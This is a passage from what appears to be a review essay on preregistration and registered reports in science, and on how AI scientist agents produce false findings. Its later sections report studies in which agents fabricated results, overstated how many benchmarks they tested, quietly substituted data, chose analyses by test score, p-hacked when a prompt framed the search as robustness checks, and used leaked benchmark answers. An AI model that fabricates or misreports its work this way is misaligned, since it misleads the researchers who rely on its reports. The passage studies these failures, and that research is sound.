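The result does not rule out a moderate effect on p-hacking, because the 99% confidence interval for the share of positive results in registered studies runs from about 55% to about 79%. Larger samples could also have hidden a fall in false positives, as in the second row of the table. Van den Akker and colleagues still found no difference after adjusting for sample size, which counts against that explanation, but they call the check crude.

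They also had to count results differently in the two groups. For registered studies, they counted the first result for each registered hypothesis. Unregistered papers seldom make clear which results were meant as tests, so there they counted every result not labelled exploratory or a routine check. That probably included many minor results that were less often significant, and so understated the rate of positive results in unregistered studies. Earlier researchers who looked only at each paper's main hypothesis found much higher rates of positive results in unregistered work.

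### A field where most positive results are probably false

The number of false findings is unusually easy to estimate in parapsychology, because if psychic abilities don't exist, every positive result is false.

The Koestler Parapsychology Unit at the University of Edinburgh has run a study registry since 2012. Its administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for revisions to almost every one. They then post the plan publicly, and researchers cannot change or withdraw it once testing has begun. Wiseman and Watt compared the registry's confirmatory studies with unregistered experiments in the same journals over the same period. The registered experiments supported 16 of 100 hypotheses, while the unregistered ones supported 95 of 204 (46.6%). Because one experiment can test several related hypotheses, they also counted the experiments that supported at least one,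 and found that 33% of the registered experiments and 63% of the unregistered ones did.

Even 16% is roughly three times the 5% that honest tests of false hypotheses should give. Missing results could account for some of the excess. Of the 53 confirmatory studies in the registry, 15 had no posted results that Wiseman and Watt could count. If all 15 had tested the usual number of hypotheses and found nothing, the rate would fall to about 11%. Much of the remaining excess may come from experimental faults that registration cannot correct, such as poor randomisation or a participant picking up ordinary sensory clues.

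Wiseman and Watt suggest that this registry succeeded where ordinary ones in psychology did not because someone scrutinised each plan and nobody could hide a study afterwards. This is plausible and fits the weak results for bare registrations in economics. But the evidence comes from one small registry in an unusual field, and Wiseman and Watt call their findings "indicative rather than definitive". Watt also helped to found the registry and still runs it, and the researchers who used it may have been more careful, or more sceptical, than those who didn't.

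### Plans that researchers did not follow

A plan can only constrain researchers who follow it, or who tell readers when they don't. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 against its protocol or registry entry. All five journals endorsed guidelines that require authors to report each outcome they had specified and declare any change, so a declared change counted as correct reporting.

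Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) broke the guidelines. The papers correctly reported 76% of the prespecified primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, an average of more than five per trial, without identifying them as new.

Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The replies showed that some editors did not accept the rule they had endorsed. The *Annals of Internal Medicine*, for example, suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect a trial's main results.

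The 87% figure includes trials whose only faults concerned secondary outcomes. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which supplied 22 of the trials, authors correctly reported 96% of primary outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues did not measure whether the changes made treatments look better, but they cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which a typical study found primary-outcome discrepancies in 31% of trials. Eight of those studies checked the direction of the changes and found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

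Psychologists have done no better. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, collected all 23 articles that had earned a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. The articles had 38 registered plans between them. Eleven plans were impossible to assess, four because it was unclear which document was the final plan and seven because they left out basic details such as the sample size or the statistical analysis. That left 27 studies:

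- Two followed their plans in every respect.
- One departed from its plan and disclosed every change.
- Twenty-four (89%) contained at least one change that the authors had not fully disclosed.

The undisclosed changes often affected choices that can produce false positives. They concerned the statistical analysis in 13 studies, the rules for excluding participants in 12 and the sample size in 5.

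Many of the changes were innocent, and some were trivial. One team that had planned to test 80 children recruited an extra child by mistake, tested 81, and disclosed the change. When Claesen and colleagues wrote to the researchers, some explained that reviewers had asked for a different analysis. Others had thought a detail too routine to mention, such as removing duplicate responses from one internet address. Changing a bad plan is also better than sticking to it. But a reader who sees the preregistration badge and doesn't compare the paper with the plan will assume that the researchers did what they had planned.

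The sample was small and came from the first years of preregistration in psychology, so practice might have improved since. A larger study, *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), compared 300 registrations with the papers that followed. It also found that plans often lacked detail and that undisclosed changes were frequent, especially in data collection, statistical models and exclusions. It found no improvement over time. Claesen and colleagues cite a study of 20 gambling papers which did find that plans became more specific between 2017 and 2020 and that researchers followed them more closely, although 65% of the papers still contained undisclosed changes. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, or 28% of those assessed, had kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

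Checking whether researchers followed their plans takes a lot of work. Goldacre and colleagues spent one to seven hours on each trial, and at least two people examined every one. Such checks also favor vague plans. Claesen and colleagues gave researchers the benefit of the doubt when a plan was too vague to show whether they had deviated from it.

### Registering the code

*Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking*, a paper from November 2025, states its conclusion in its title. Rubin's proposal to register code that analyses the data automatically would address this problem.

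A plan written in words can sound precise and still permit many analyses. Suppose the researchers in the dementia example register a plan to "compare new diagnoses between the two drugs, adjusting for age and general health". They still have to decide which illnesses count towards general health, whether to treat age as a number or in bands, and what to do about patients who switch drugs. With three reasonable options for each decision, 27 different analyses would fit the plan. A researcher could run them all, report the best, and truthfully say that it followed the registration. Claesen and colleagues found this problem in a real plan, which listed possible predictors for a statistical model without saying which ones the model would contain. They did not count the published model as a deviation, because it was compatible with the plan.

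Registering the analysis code leaves researchers only one analysis to run. It also makes checking much easier, because anyone with the data can run the code and see whether it produces the published number. But researchers have to know in advance what form the data will take, and their code may fail if the data contain something unexpected. Someone could also tamper with the data before the code runs.

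### Who chooses to register

In most of these comparisons, the researchers chose whether to register. Van den Akker and colleagues point out that those who do may be more junior, more conscientious or more concerned about good practice than those who don't. Such people would probably produce fewer false findings anyway, so their good habits would make registration look more effective than it is.

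The bias could also make registration look less effective than it is. Researchers with a surprising claim might register to persuade sceptics, and surprising claims are more often false. Others register only because a journal requires it. We therefore can't assume that the comparisons overstate what registration achieves, or correct for the bias by subtracting something from the apparent benefit.

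Matching and statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences. Van den Akker and colleagues matched studies by topic and year. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for author characteristics and the journal, because they found that trials in the five most prestigious economics journals were 25 percentage points more likely to be registered and that researchers working alone were less likely to register. Neither team had a measure of researchers' conscientiousness.

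Kaplan and Irvin's comparison largely avoids this problem because registration was universal in their later period, but it introduces another by comparing trials from different decades. Assigning researchers at random to register or not would avoid both problems, but none of these teams did so.

Self-selection also makes it hard to predict what a compulsory rule would do. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the link between voluntary plans and credible results might not hold if journals required a plan from everyone. Evidence from volunteers is therefore an uncertain guide to what would happen if AI scientists had to register their hypotheses.

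Compulsory registration has one benefit that doesn't depend on comparing groups. In PLOS's *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, Hilda Bastian reports on a 2024 workshop at the Royal Society in London, where Isabelle Boutron described how trial registries let regulators and researchers see which planned trials never published their results. Reviewers can then ask for the missing data, or at least allow for its absence. This works in medicine because almost every trial is registered. In a field where few researchers register, nobody can tell how many studies are missing. Even in medicine, many reviewers don't search the registries. In anaesthesiology, only 12% of systematic reviews had done so.

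### The retraction of a favourable result

A prominent paper, *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, seemed to offer the direct evidence that these comparisons lack. It reported that new findings replicated at a high rate when laboratories used practices meant to increase rigour, including preregistration. Protzko and colleagues, who included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, promoted the paper widely as a success for reform.

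Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer critiqued the paper, and *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted it in 2024 after an investigation that lasted more than seven months. According to the retraction notice, the authors had misstated the hypotheses their project was designed to test and wrongly stated that they had preregistered the measures and analyses behind the claim in the title. They had also chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, and had reported the data incompletely.

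In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica describes reviewing the paper for the journal's investigation. She found that the authors used "original discoveries" sometimes for the results of early pilot studies and sometimes for those of later confirmatory ones, so it was unclear what had replicated. They wrote that the pilots were preregistered, but she could find registrations for only a handful. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who writes for the same blog, replied that much published research has similar faults and is never retracted, so the journal was holding this paper to a higher standard than most.

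The retraction removes a reported replication rate and, with it, the main claim that preregistration and related practices had been shown to produce reliable discoveries. It does not show that preregistered findings replicate badly. The critics argued that even if the rate had stood, the study's design could not show that those practices had caused it. The remaining evidence concerns positive results, effect sizes and p-values near the significance threshold, none of which directly measures how many findings are false.

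The project's files were public on the Open Science Framework, so outsiders could compare the paper's claims about preregistration with what the authors had filed. The editors and reviewers who first accepted the paper could have made the same comparison. One reviewer had objected before publication that the authors gave too little detail about the pilots, but the journal published the paper anyway.

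## Did registered reports do better?

Researchers who preregister a study and find nothing may still struggle to publish it. A registered report removes that risk, because the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the result. Registered reports contain far fewer positive results than ordinary articles, and reviewers rate their methods more highly. But nobody appears to have checked whether findings from registered reports replicate more often, and it is unclear which part of the procedure matters most.

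### How the procedure works

Researchers first submit the introduction and methods of their paper, including their hypotheses and planned analyses. Referees judge whether the question is important and whether the methods can answer it. In the dementia example, a referee might object that doctors tend to prescribe the drug to healthier patients, and ask for a better comparison group. The researchers can still make that change. In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), Sarah Schiavone points out that referees of an ordinary paper can only identify what went wrong, because the research is over.

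Once the plan satisfies the referees, the journal grants in-principle acceptance. This commits it to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers carry out the plan competently. They collect the data only after this acceptance.

The finished paper goes through a second review. Nosek (2022) writes in *NSF Science of Science Proposal* that referees check whether the researchers kept to the plan, separated planned from unplanned analyses and interpreted the findings accurately. They ignore whether the results are positive or interesting. *Registered Reports Guidelines*, a template that any journal may adapt, also lets authors explore the data and report unexpected findings.

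A journal that accepts a paper before the results are known takes a risk, because readers learn very little from a null result in a weak study. The *Journal of Consumer Research*, or JCR (2026), suggests ways to reduce this risk in its guidelines, such as designing a study that can estimate an important effect precisely. Authors can also define in advance what would make their test informative enough to publish.

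### Fewer positive results

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared registered reports in psychology with a random sample of standard articles, checking whether each paper reported at least partial support for its first hypothesis. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) gives the rates as 44% for registered reports and 96% for standard articles.

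A positive result rate of 96% is too high for the published literature to be a complete record of what psychologists test. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 90% power would support only about 90% of them, and Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology* describes the field's power as notoriously low. Counting partial support as support probably raised the reported rate a little.

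Selective publication is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose researchers run 100 studies and get 44 positive and 56 null results. For selective publication alone to make 96% of published results positive, authors and journals would have to suppress 54 of the 56 null results. More likely, researchers also turn some null results into positive ones through p-hacking and HARKing, or test safer hypotheses in ordinary articles.

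The two samples in this comparison came mostly from different journals, and journals that offer registered reports may have stricter standards for everything they publish. O'Mahony therefore matched each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields with two standard articles from the same journal and period, and counted every hypothesis. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in sport and exercise science, with 10 registered reports and 59 standard articles.

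| Share of hypotheses supported | Registered reports | Standard articles |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel, Schijen and Lakens: psychology, first hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| O’Mahony: psychology and health, average per article | 46% | 78% |
| Tsai and colleagues: sport science, first hypothesis | 70% | 86% |
| Tsai and colleagues: sport science, all hypotheses | 54% | 79% |

The gap is smaller in the comparisons that matched articles by journal, but it doesn't disappear. O'Mahony's coders knew which articles were registered reports, and O'Mahony had not preregistered the study, so the coders' expectations could have influenced some judgments. The sport-science result is weaker because it depends on only ten registered reports. The difference in first hypotheses could be chance (p = 0.095). The p-value is much lower for the difference across all hypotheses (p < 0.001), but hypotheses in the same paper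 often succeed or fail together, so 41 hypotheses from ten papers provide less evidence than 41 from separate papers.

Wiseman and Watt note that the early parapsychology papers Johnson's journal accepted in advance also contained fewer significant results than traditional articles.

### Replications and riskier hypotheses

Researchers often use registered reports to repeat earlier studies, and many earlier findings don't hold up. In an early version of the psychology comparison, Scheel found that 42 of 68 registered reports contained a replication, while none of the 142 standard articles did. Among the registered reports, 36% of those with a replication and 54% of those without one reported support for their hypothesis, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.112).

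If we compare only original studies, the gap between registered reports and standard articles shrinks from 53 percentage points to 42, so replications seem to explain about a fifth of it. There were only 26 original registered reports, so their true rate of support could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 71%, but even 71% is well below the 96% for standard articles.

Researchers may also save their riskier hypotheses for registered reports, since the journal will publish the result even if it is null. This explanation is harder to rule out. Experts who don't know the results could rate how plausible each hypothesis was, but none of these comparisons included such ratings. Riskier hypotheses could account for the low rate of positive results in registered reports, but not easily for the high rate in standard articles.

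O'Mahony also reports evidence that riskier hypotheses are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Many experiments include checks on whether they worked as intended, such as whether participants paid attention or understood the task. Registered reports that included such checks passed 77% of them on average, compared with 95% for standard articles. A riskier hypothesis would not obviously make participants less attentive. Researchers may be leaving failed checks out of standard articles, or not publishing those studies at all.

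### Better studies or more careful authors?

In *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports*, Soderberg, Errington and colleagues examined the quality of the research rather than its results. They asked 353 researchers to assess 29 registered reports and 57 comparison articles on 19 criteria. Each reviewer read a registered report and a matched article in random order, and rated the question and methods before seeing the results, so an exciting finding couldn't influence those ratings.

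Registered reports received higher average ratings on all 19 criteria. According to the Center for Open Science, they scored substantially higher on the rigour of their methods and analysis and on overall quality. The differences were small and uncertain for the novelty of the question and for whether the findings would inspire new research.

More careful researchers might be more likely to choose registered reports, so Soderberg and colleagues took half of their comparison articles from the same lead authors as the registered reports. O'Mahony cites their figures on sampling plans, which describe how researchers decided how many participants to recruit. These plans appeared in 90% of the registered reports, 29% of the articles by the same lead authors and 17% of the other articles from the same journals.

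The difference between 17% and 29% suggests that authors who use registered reports are somewhat more careful than their colleagues. But these same authors included sampling plans more often in their registered reports than in their ordinary articles. The procedure probably explains that gap, because referees can insist on a sampling plan before they accept a registered report.

The same authors might still have saved the format for their best-planned projects. Errington, one of the study's lead authors, acknowledges that nobody assigned studies to either format at random, which makes it harder to tell what caused the difference. High ratings also don't show that a finding is true.

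### Nobody has measured replication directly

No published study appears to have replicated a sample of findings from registered reports and compared the success rate with that of ordinary findings. We therefore don't know whether positive results in registered reports are more likely to be true.

The lower rate of positive results doesn't show whether registered reports did better. Suppose they support 44% of their hypotheses and have 90% power. If false hypotheses give positive results 5% of the time, about 94% of the positive results are true. If vague plans and undisclosed changes raise that false-positive rate to 20%, registered reports could still support 44% of their hypotheses, but only about 70% of the positive results would be true.

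The nearest experiment, *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020), tested whether reviewing the plan helps replications succeed. It revisited ten replications from an earlier project, only one of which had produced a significant result. The original authors had objected to the replication designs before data collection, and critics argued that better designs would have been more successful. Ebersole and colleagues revised the designs, submitted them for formal peer review, and had several laboratories run both the old and the new versions. The median total sample per finding was about 1,280 participants.

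Review made almost no difference. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.05 with the reviewed designs and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. This is good evidence that poor designs did not cause most of the failed replications. It is weaker evidence about whether registered reports help, because if the true effects were close to zero, no referee could have improved the designs enough to find them. Reviewing the design of a new study might still prevent a false finding.

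In 2022, Nosek and colleagues proposed a randomised trial of registered reports. It could separate the effect of the format from the effects of riskier hypotheses and more careful authors, but no results appear to have been published.

### Did authors keep to their plans?

The second review should catch researchers who depart from their plans, but there is little evidence on how well it works. *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, by Clayson, Carbine and colleagues, examined research that records the brain's electrical activity, where analysts have many choices. It found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports, of which 92 had led to published papers. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, only 15 of those papers (16%) fully followed their plans. On average, a paper matched 60% of its registered plan.

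These figures combine registered reports with ordinary preregistrations, so they don't show how well registered reports did on their own. Clayson thinks busy researchers neglect to report small changes, and does not suspect fraud. Clayson suggests, among other things, that journals find referees willing to check papers carefully against their plans. Referees already do this in the second review of a registered report, so the suggestion matters most for ordinary preregistrations.

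Referees also let vague hypotheses through. O'Mahony expected registered reports to state their hypotheses more clearly, but found that on average 69% of the hypotheses in a registered report were clearly identifiable, compared with 68% in a standard article. HARKing may have inflated the figure for standard articles, since it is easy to state a precise hypothesis after seeing the result. But O'Mahony cites a 2022 paper by Scheel, who found many hypotheses in registered reports so unclear that it was impossible to tell how they were tested.

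### Timestamp, review or guaranteed publication?

A registered report combines a timestamped plan, outside review of that plan and a promise to publish. Comparing registered reports with standard articles can't show which of the three caused any difference in results. This matters a great deal for a rule that AI-generated hypotheses carry a timestamped prediction, because the rule would require only the timestamp.

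The timestamp probably does little by itself, since plain preregistration made little difference in psychology and economics. But Schäfer and Schwarz found similar average effects in registered reports and other preregistered papers (correlations of 0.18 and 0.22), which is some evidence that review and guaranteed publication don't make a large difference.

The evidence for outside review is stronger. The Koestler parapsychology registry offered review but no promise of publication, and its studies still had a much lower rate of positive results than unregistered ones. But its rule against withdrawing a study may have mattered as much as the review.

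The simplest explanation for the many null results in registered reports is guaranteed publication, which gets null results into print and removes much of the motive to p-hack. Review is less likely to have this effect by itself, because referees often ask for larger samples, and larger samples produce more positive results when the hypotheses are true. But no study has isolated the effect of the guarantee. A journal could do so by reviewing finished papers with the results hidden, which would provide the guarantee without a timestamp.

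If guaranteed publication is what matters, a rule that requires only a timestamp would leave out the most useful part. Fixing this would be fairly easy because it wouldn't require a journal. A public registry could post the outcome of every prediction, including the failures.

If outside review is what matters, the remedy would take a lot of work, because experts would have to read each plan before the test. Forward predictions remove some of the need for that review, since nobody can search through data that do not yet exist. But a forward prediction can still rest on a poor comparison. If doctors prescribe the blood-pressure drug mainly to healthier patients, those patients may well have 10% to 30% fewer dementia diagnoses by 2030, as the AI scientist predicted, even if the drug has no effect on dementia.

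## How do AI systems produce false findings?

Researchers can run an AI scientist a thousand times to see how often it goes wrong, which they can't do with a human team. They can also give it data for which they already know the right answer. Such experiments have found three main ways that AI systems produce false findings. A system can invent data, results or citations, search through many analyses and report only the best, or hold on to a hypothesis that its own evidence has refuted.

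### Invented data, results and citations

Early chatbots were notorious for inventing citations. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models and found that they rarely invented citations, though some models still do. This was one of 50 widely cited findings about language models that they retested, 44% of which had largely disappeared in newer models. Evidence about older models may therefore not apply to current ones, and some of the most detailed evidence on AI scientists comes from models that are a year or more old.

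Invented results are harder to spot than invented citations, because a reader can't look them up. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents a data set and a hypothesis to test. In pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports in which all the results were made up. Others recalled the published answer from their training data without analysing the data set. A recalled answer may well be correct, but it adds no evidence beyond the study it came from.

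AI systems also replace the data they were given with more convenient data. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source AI scientists that can take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. They invented a task so that the answers could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each system had to build a program that sorts strings of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject" according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

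Luo and colleagues checked whether two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, would train on the test answers. They gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so that even a program that had worked out the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. A higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test answers. Neither system did, but one Agent Laboratory run scored 71% when the expected maximum was 70%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the data. In another run, Agent Laboratory made its own data set and gave faster training or prototyping as the reason in its logs. The papers from these two runs didn't mention the changes. The AI Scientist v2 made similar substitutions in five runs, and its papers sometimes left them out too.

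An agent may also exaggerate how much work it did. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a paper by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that claimed to have tested a method on 87 benchmarks when the files supported only 20. OpenAI's agent Codex fabricated less, partly because it ran much narrower experiments and so had less to exaggerate.

These faults seem to be common. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories found integrity defects in 114 of the 135 AI-generated papers they assessed, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Only three of the nine agents they tested produced any paper that passed the integrity review. These numbers would be easier to interpret if the same reviewers had applied the same standard to papers by people.

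### Undisclosed search over many analyses

An AI system can mislead without fabricating anything if it tries many analyses and reports only the best one. Some AI scientist systems are designed to run several versions of an experiment and use an internal scoring step to choose which one to write up.

Luo and colleagues tested whether that step favours lucky results. In machine learning, researchers build a program on training data, compare versions on validation data, and then measure how well the chosen version works by using separate test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five versions of a project that ranked in the same order on all three sets. They then swapped the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and asked each system to choose again. An unbiased system would have kept its original choice. Both systems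 systematically favoured versions with high test scores, even when the other scores were poor.

Choosing a program by its test score is another form of p-hacking, because the score no longer measures how well the program will do on new data. Developers could fix this design flaw by hiding the test scores until the system has chosen a program.

AI systems can choose benchmarks badly without favoring the ones that make their results look better. When Luo and colleagues asked for four benchmarks from a list of 20, Agent Laboratory picked the first four in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, whatever they were. The AI Scientist v2 picked easy benchmarks more often when it could see the best existing score on each one. In that case, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't see the scores. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system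 picked the performance measure that made its results look best.

Those systems ran on models from 2024 and 2025, but newer models also produce too many false positives. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents analysed simulated data in which every true effect was zero. Claude Sonnet reported a significant result 74% of the time and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 54%, compared with the 5% expected from a single planned test.

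In an analysis of employment data, whether a result was significant depended mostly on two choices: which measure of employment to use and whether to adjust for differences between chains of businesses. An economist could defend either option in both cases, so the agents were apparently not just searching for significant results. Two leading AI models reviewed analyses by agents in the same study and judged up to 99.5% of them methodologically sound. A referee who looks at one analysis at a time would therefore find little to object to, even if another sound analysis would have given the opposite answer.

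An operator can produce a false finding without asking any agent to do anything wrong. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses using four language models and three data sets, including one on whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Agents given the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate often reached opposite conclusions. Human analysts given the same data also disagree, but organising a few dozen teams takes months or years. Someone with a computing budget could run 100 neutral agents in an afternoon and publish only the most convenient report, which could describe its own analysis accurately but omit the other 99.

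Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions, telling some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and others to look hard for analyses that supported it. The share of agents that judged the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher under the instructions most favourable to the hypothesis than under the least favourable on one data set, and 66 points higher on another. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made much less difference. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the analyses from agents with the most favourable instructions, compared with 23% from agents with neutral instructions, but the instructions still affected the conclusions among the analyses that passed.

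### What different prompts produce

Most researchers would not openly tell an agent to p-hack, and an agent might refuse if they did. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a Stanford working paper, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) had the two coding agents reanalyse data from four published political-science papers with null or nearly null results. They used eight prompts, which combined two ways of describing the research with four levels of pressure to find a significant result. They ran each agent ten times on every combination of paper and prompt, for a total of 640 sessions.

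According to *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), AI agents given ordinary prompts produced stable estimates. When a prompt asked outright for a significant result, the agents refused, calling it scientific misconduct, and their estimates did not change. But when a prompt presented the search for such a result as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents systematically tried alternative analyses and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the original study's design left more choices open.

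The successful prompt worked because it resembled the robustness checks that Lakens recommends. Such a check becomes p-hacking when someone keeps only the largest estimate. An agent with only the prompt can't determine what its user will do with the results, so relying on the agent to refuse is weak protection against p-hacking.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) distinguishes a model's ability to reach the right conclusion from the stability of its conclusions when someone hints at the answer they want. A model can do well on neutral questions but still change its conclusions in response to such hints, so a benchmark with only neutral questions would not detect the problem.

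Balani and Panda ran their own test of stability, in which a model interpreted a summary of results but could not choose the analysis. The four summaries described a real effect, a large study that found no effect, a study too small to settle the matter, and an apparent effect that disappeared after adjusting for response length. They paired each summary with four prompts and collected 30 responses to each combination, 480 in all.

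With a neutral prompt, the model made one factual error in 120 responses. When told to be brutally critical, it cast doubt on the real effect in 29 of 30 responses. When told to search for any sign of significance, it made errors in all 30 responses about the small study. Unexpectedly, most of those responses correctly declined to claim an effect but then went too far and called the result a credible null. The same prompt never made the model claim an effect in the large null study, although it made the tone more positive in 27 of 30 responses. No prompt produced a factual error about the effect that disappeared after adjustment.

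Another AI model judged all the responses, and a more lenient judge might have passed some of the 30 about the small study. Even so, the test suggests that a user who asks for harsh criticism as a precaution may get a false claim of no effect, which is also a false finding.

### Failure to give up a refuted hypothesis

Scientists have to accept the result of a fair test even when it is unwelcome. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI agents accept such results, using more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. In one domain, the agent had to identify the ions dissolved in a small sample of liquid. A good chemist would make a guess, choose a test that could rule it out, and change the guess if the test did.

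Ríos-García and colleagues had a language model label each step of the agents' records, for example as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence or change of belief. In 68% of the records, the agent gathered evidence that it then didn't use. The agent never changed a belief in 71% of the records, and it revised a belief because the evidence had refuted it in only 26%. Agents ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in just 7% of the records.

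The 68% figure probably overstates how often ignored evidence leads to a false finding. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks such as setting up a molecular simulation, where the agent mainly has to follow a known procedure. It was 60% in tasks where the agent had to form and test hypotheses. Some agents also had no reason to revise their first guess, because it was right. More worryingly, 63% of the records from the hypothesis tasks contained a claim that the agent never tested.

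The three models in the study were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and current models are much stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the records, including its own. The results still give some reason to doubt that improving the software that gives a model its tools and instructions would solve the problem. That software accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, while the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%.

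Bisht and colleagues cite these results and attribute them to the training data. Most dead ends go unpublished, so the literature used to train models contains few examples of scientists abandoning an idea. They point to a 2025 experiment by Ding and Li, in which language models in a simulated laboratory could extend known results but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis. There is also evidence that training on failures helps. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on unpublished records that included failed attempts to make new crystals, and it predicted the right conditions better than experienced chemists did.

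Models also rarely propose that an effect is absent. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, took the research questions from 121,640 preprints, removed the authors' hypotheses, and asked 26 language models to propose their own. They counted how often a hypothesis predicted no effect, as in "this drug does not delay dementia". Human authors predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model predicted it far less often. The models were more likely to predict no effect when the authors had, but in 90.6% of those cases none of them did.

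The published record is a likelier cause of this kind of agreeableness than the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model to suit human preferences. People often blame that stage, but Bao and colleagues found little support for this explanation, because models that had not been through it did not consistently propose more null hypotheses. Human authors propose them only 0.8% of the time, so the gap is small in absolute terms, but an AI scientist still almost always starts with a hypothesis that predicts an effect. A null result then counts as a failure, so rewarding success encourages further searching.

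### A society of 936 agents

The largest experiment so far suggests that agents can admit mistakes when they have a reason to. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports the results of the experiment, in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 AI agents that shared a preprint server and a chat workspace for twelve weeks in 2026. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, so other agents could check almost any result by running the code.

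In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours of announcing the result. They made 32 corrections in all. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, compared with 96% of the standard psychology articles that Scheel and colleagues examined. The topics differ too much for a direct comparison, but the agents plainly did not hide their failures as human authors do. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited them just as often. Registered reports give human researchers much the same incentive.

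An agent editor read the code behind three submissions to a journal the agents had founded and found that none of it worked as claimed. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

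The agents were much worse at interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, they treated the lack of a significant result as proof of no effect. Greenland and colleagues list this among the common misreadings of p-values, so the agents may well have learned it from people. Agents also once plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

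According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026), the study found that the agents did more rigorous research than people but introduced far fewer new concepts. The claim about rigour needs some caution because two AI models made the comparison from the text of the papers alone, and Maier notes that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. All 21 text-only AI judges in the same study failed a simple check with scrambled text.

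### Can reviewers find the flaws afterwards?

Some of these faults can't be detected from the finished paper. Luo and colleagues had an AI reviewer judge whether papers by AI scientists contained the flaws the team had studied. Given only the paper, the reviewer was right 51% of the time, about what chance would give. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also had the code and full project logs. The team recommends that journals require both the code and the logs.

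The same thing happened at the agents' journal. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. The referees' ratings were a rough guide to which problems mattered. Of the 156 criticisms they rated major, 77 overturned a paper's main conclusion, compared with 24 of the 120 they rated minor.

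AI reviewers have improved quickly since Luo and colleagues ran their test. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how many known errors AI models could find in economic policy research. The best models initially found about 30% of them, and 18 months later, in July 2026, one model found 99% in papers with a single error each. This improvement makes AI reviewers much more useful for catching wrong numbers and faulty methods, but it helps less with undisclosed search, because a paper that correctly reports the best of 20 sound analyses may contain no errors. To detect the search, a reviewer would need the records of the other 19 analyses.

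### The arithmetic of scale

An AI scientist can test far more hypotheses than a person can, and most of them may be false. The more of them are false, the lower the positive predictive value of its findings:

positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

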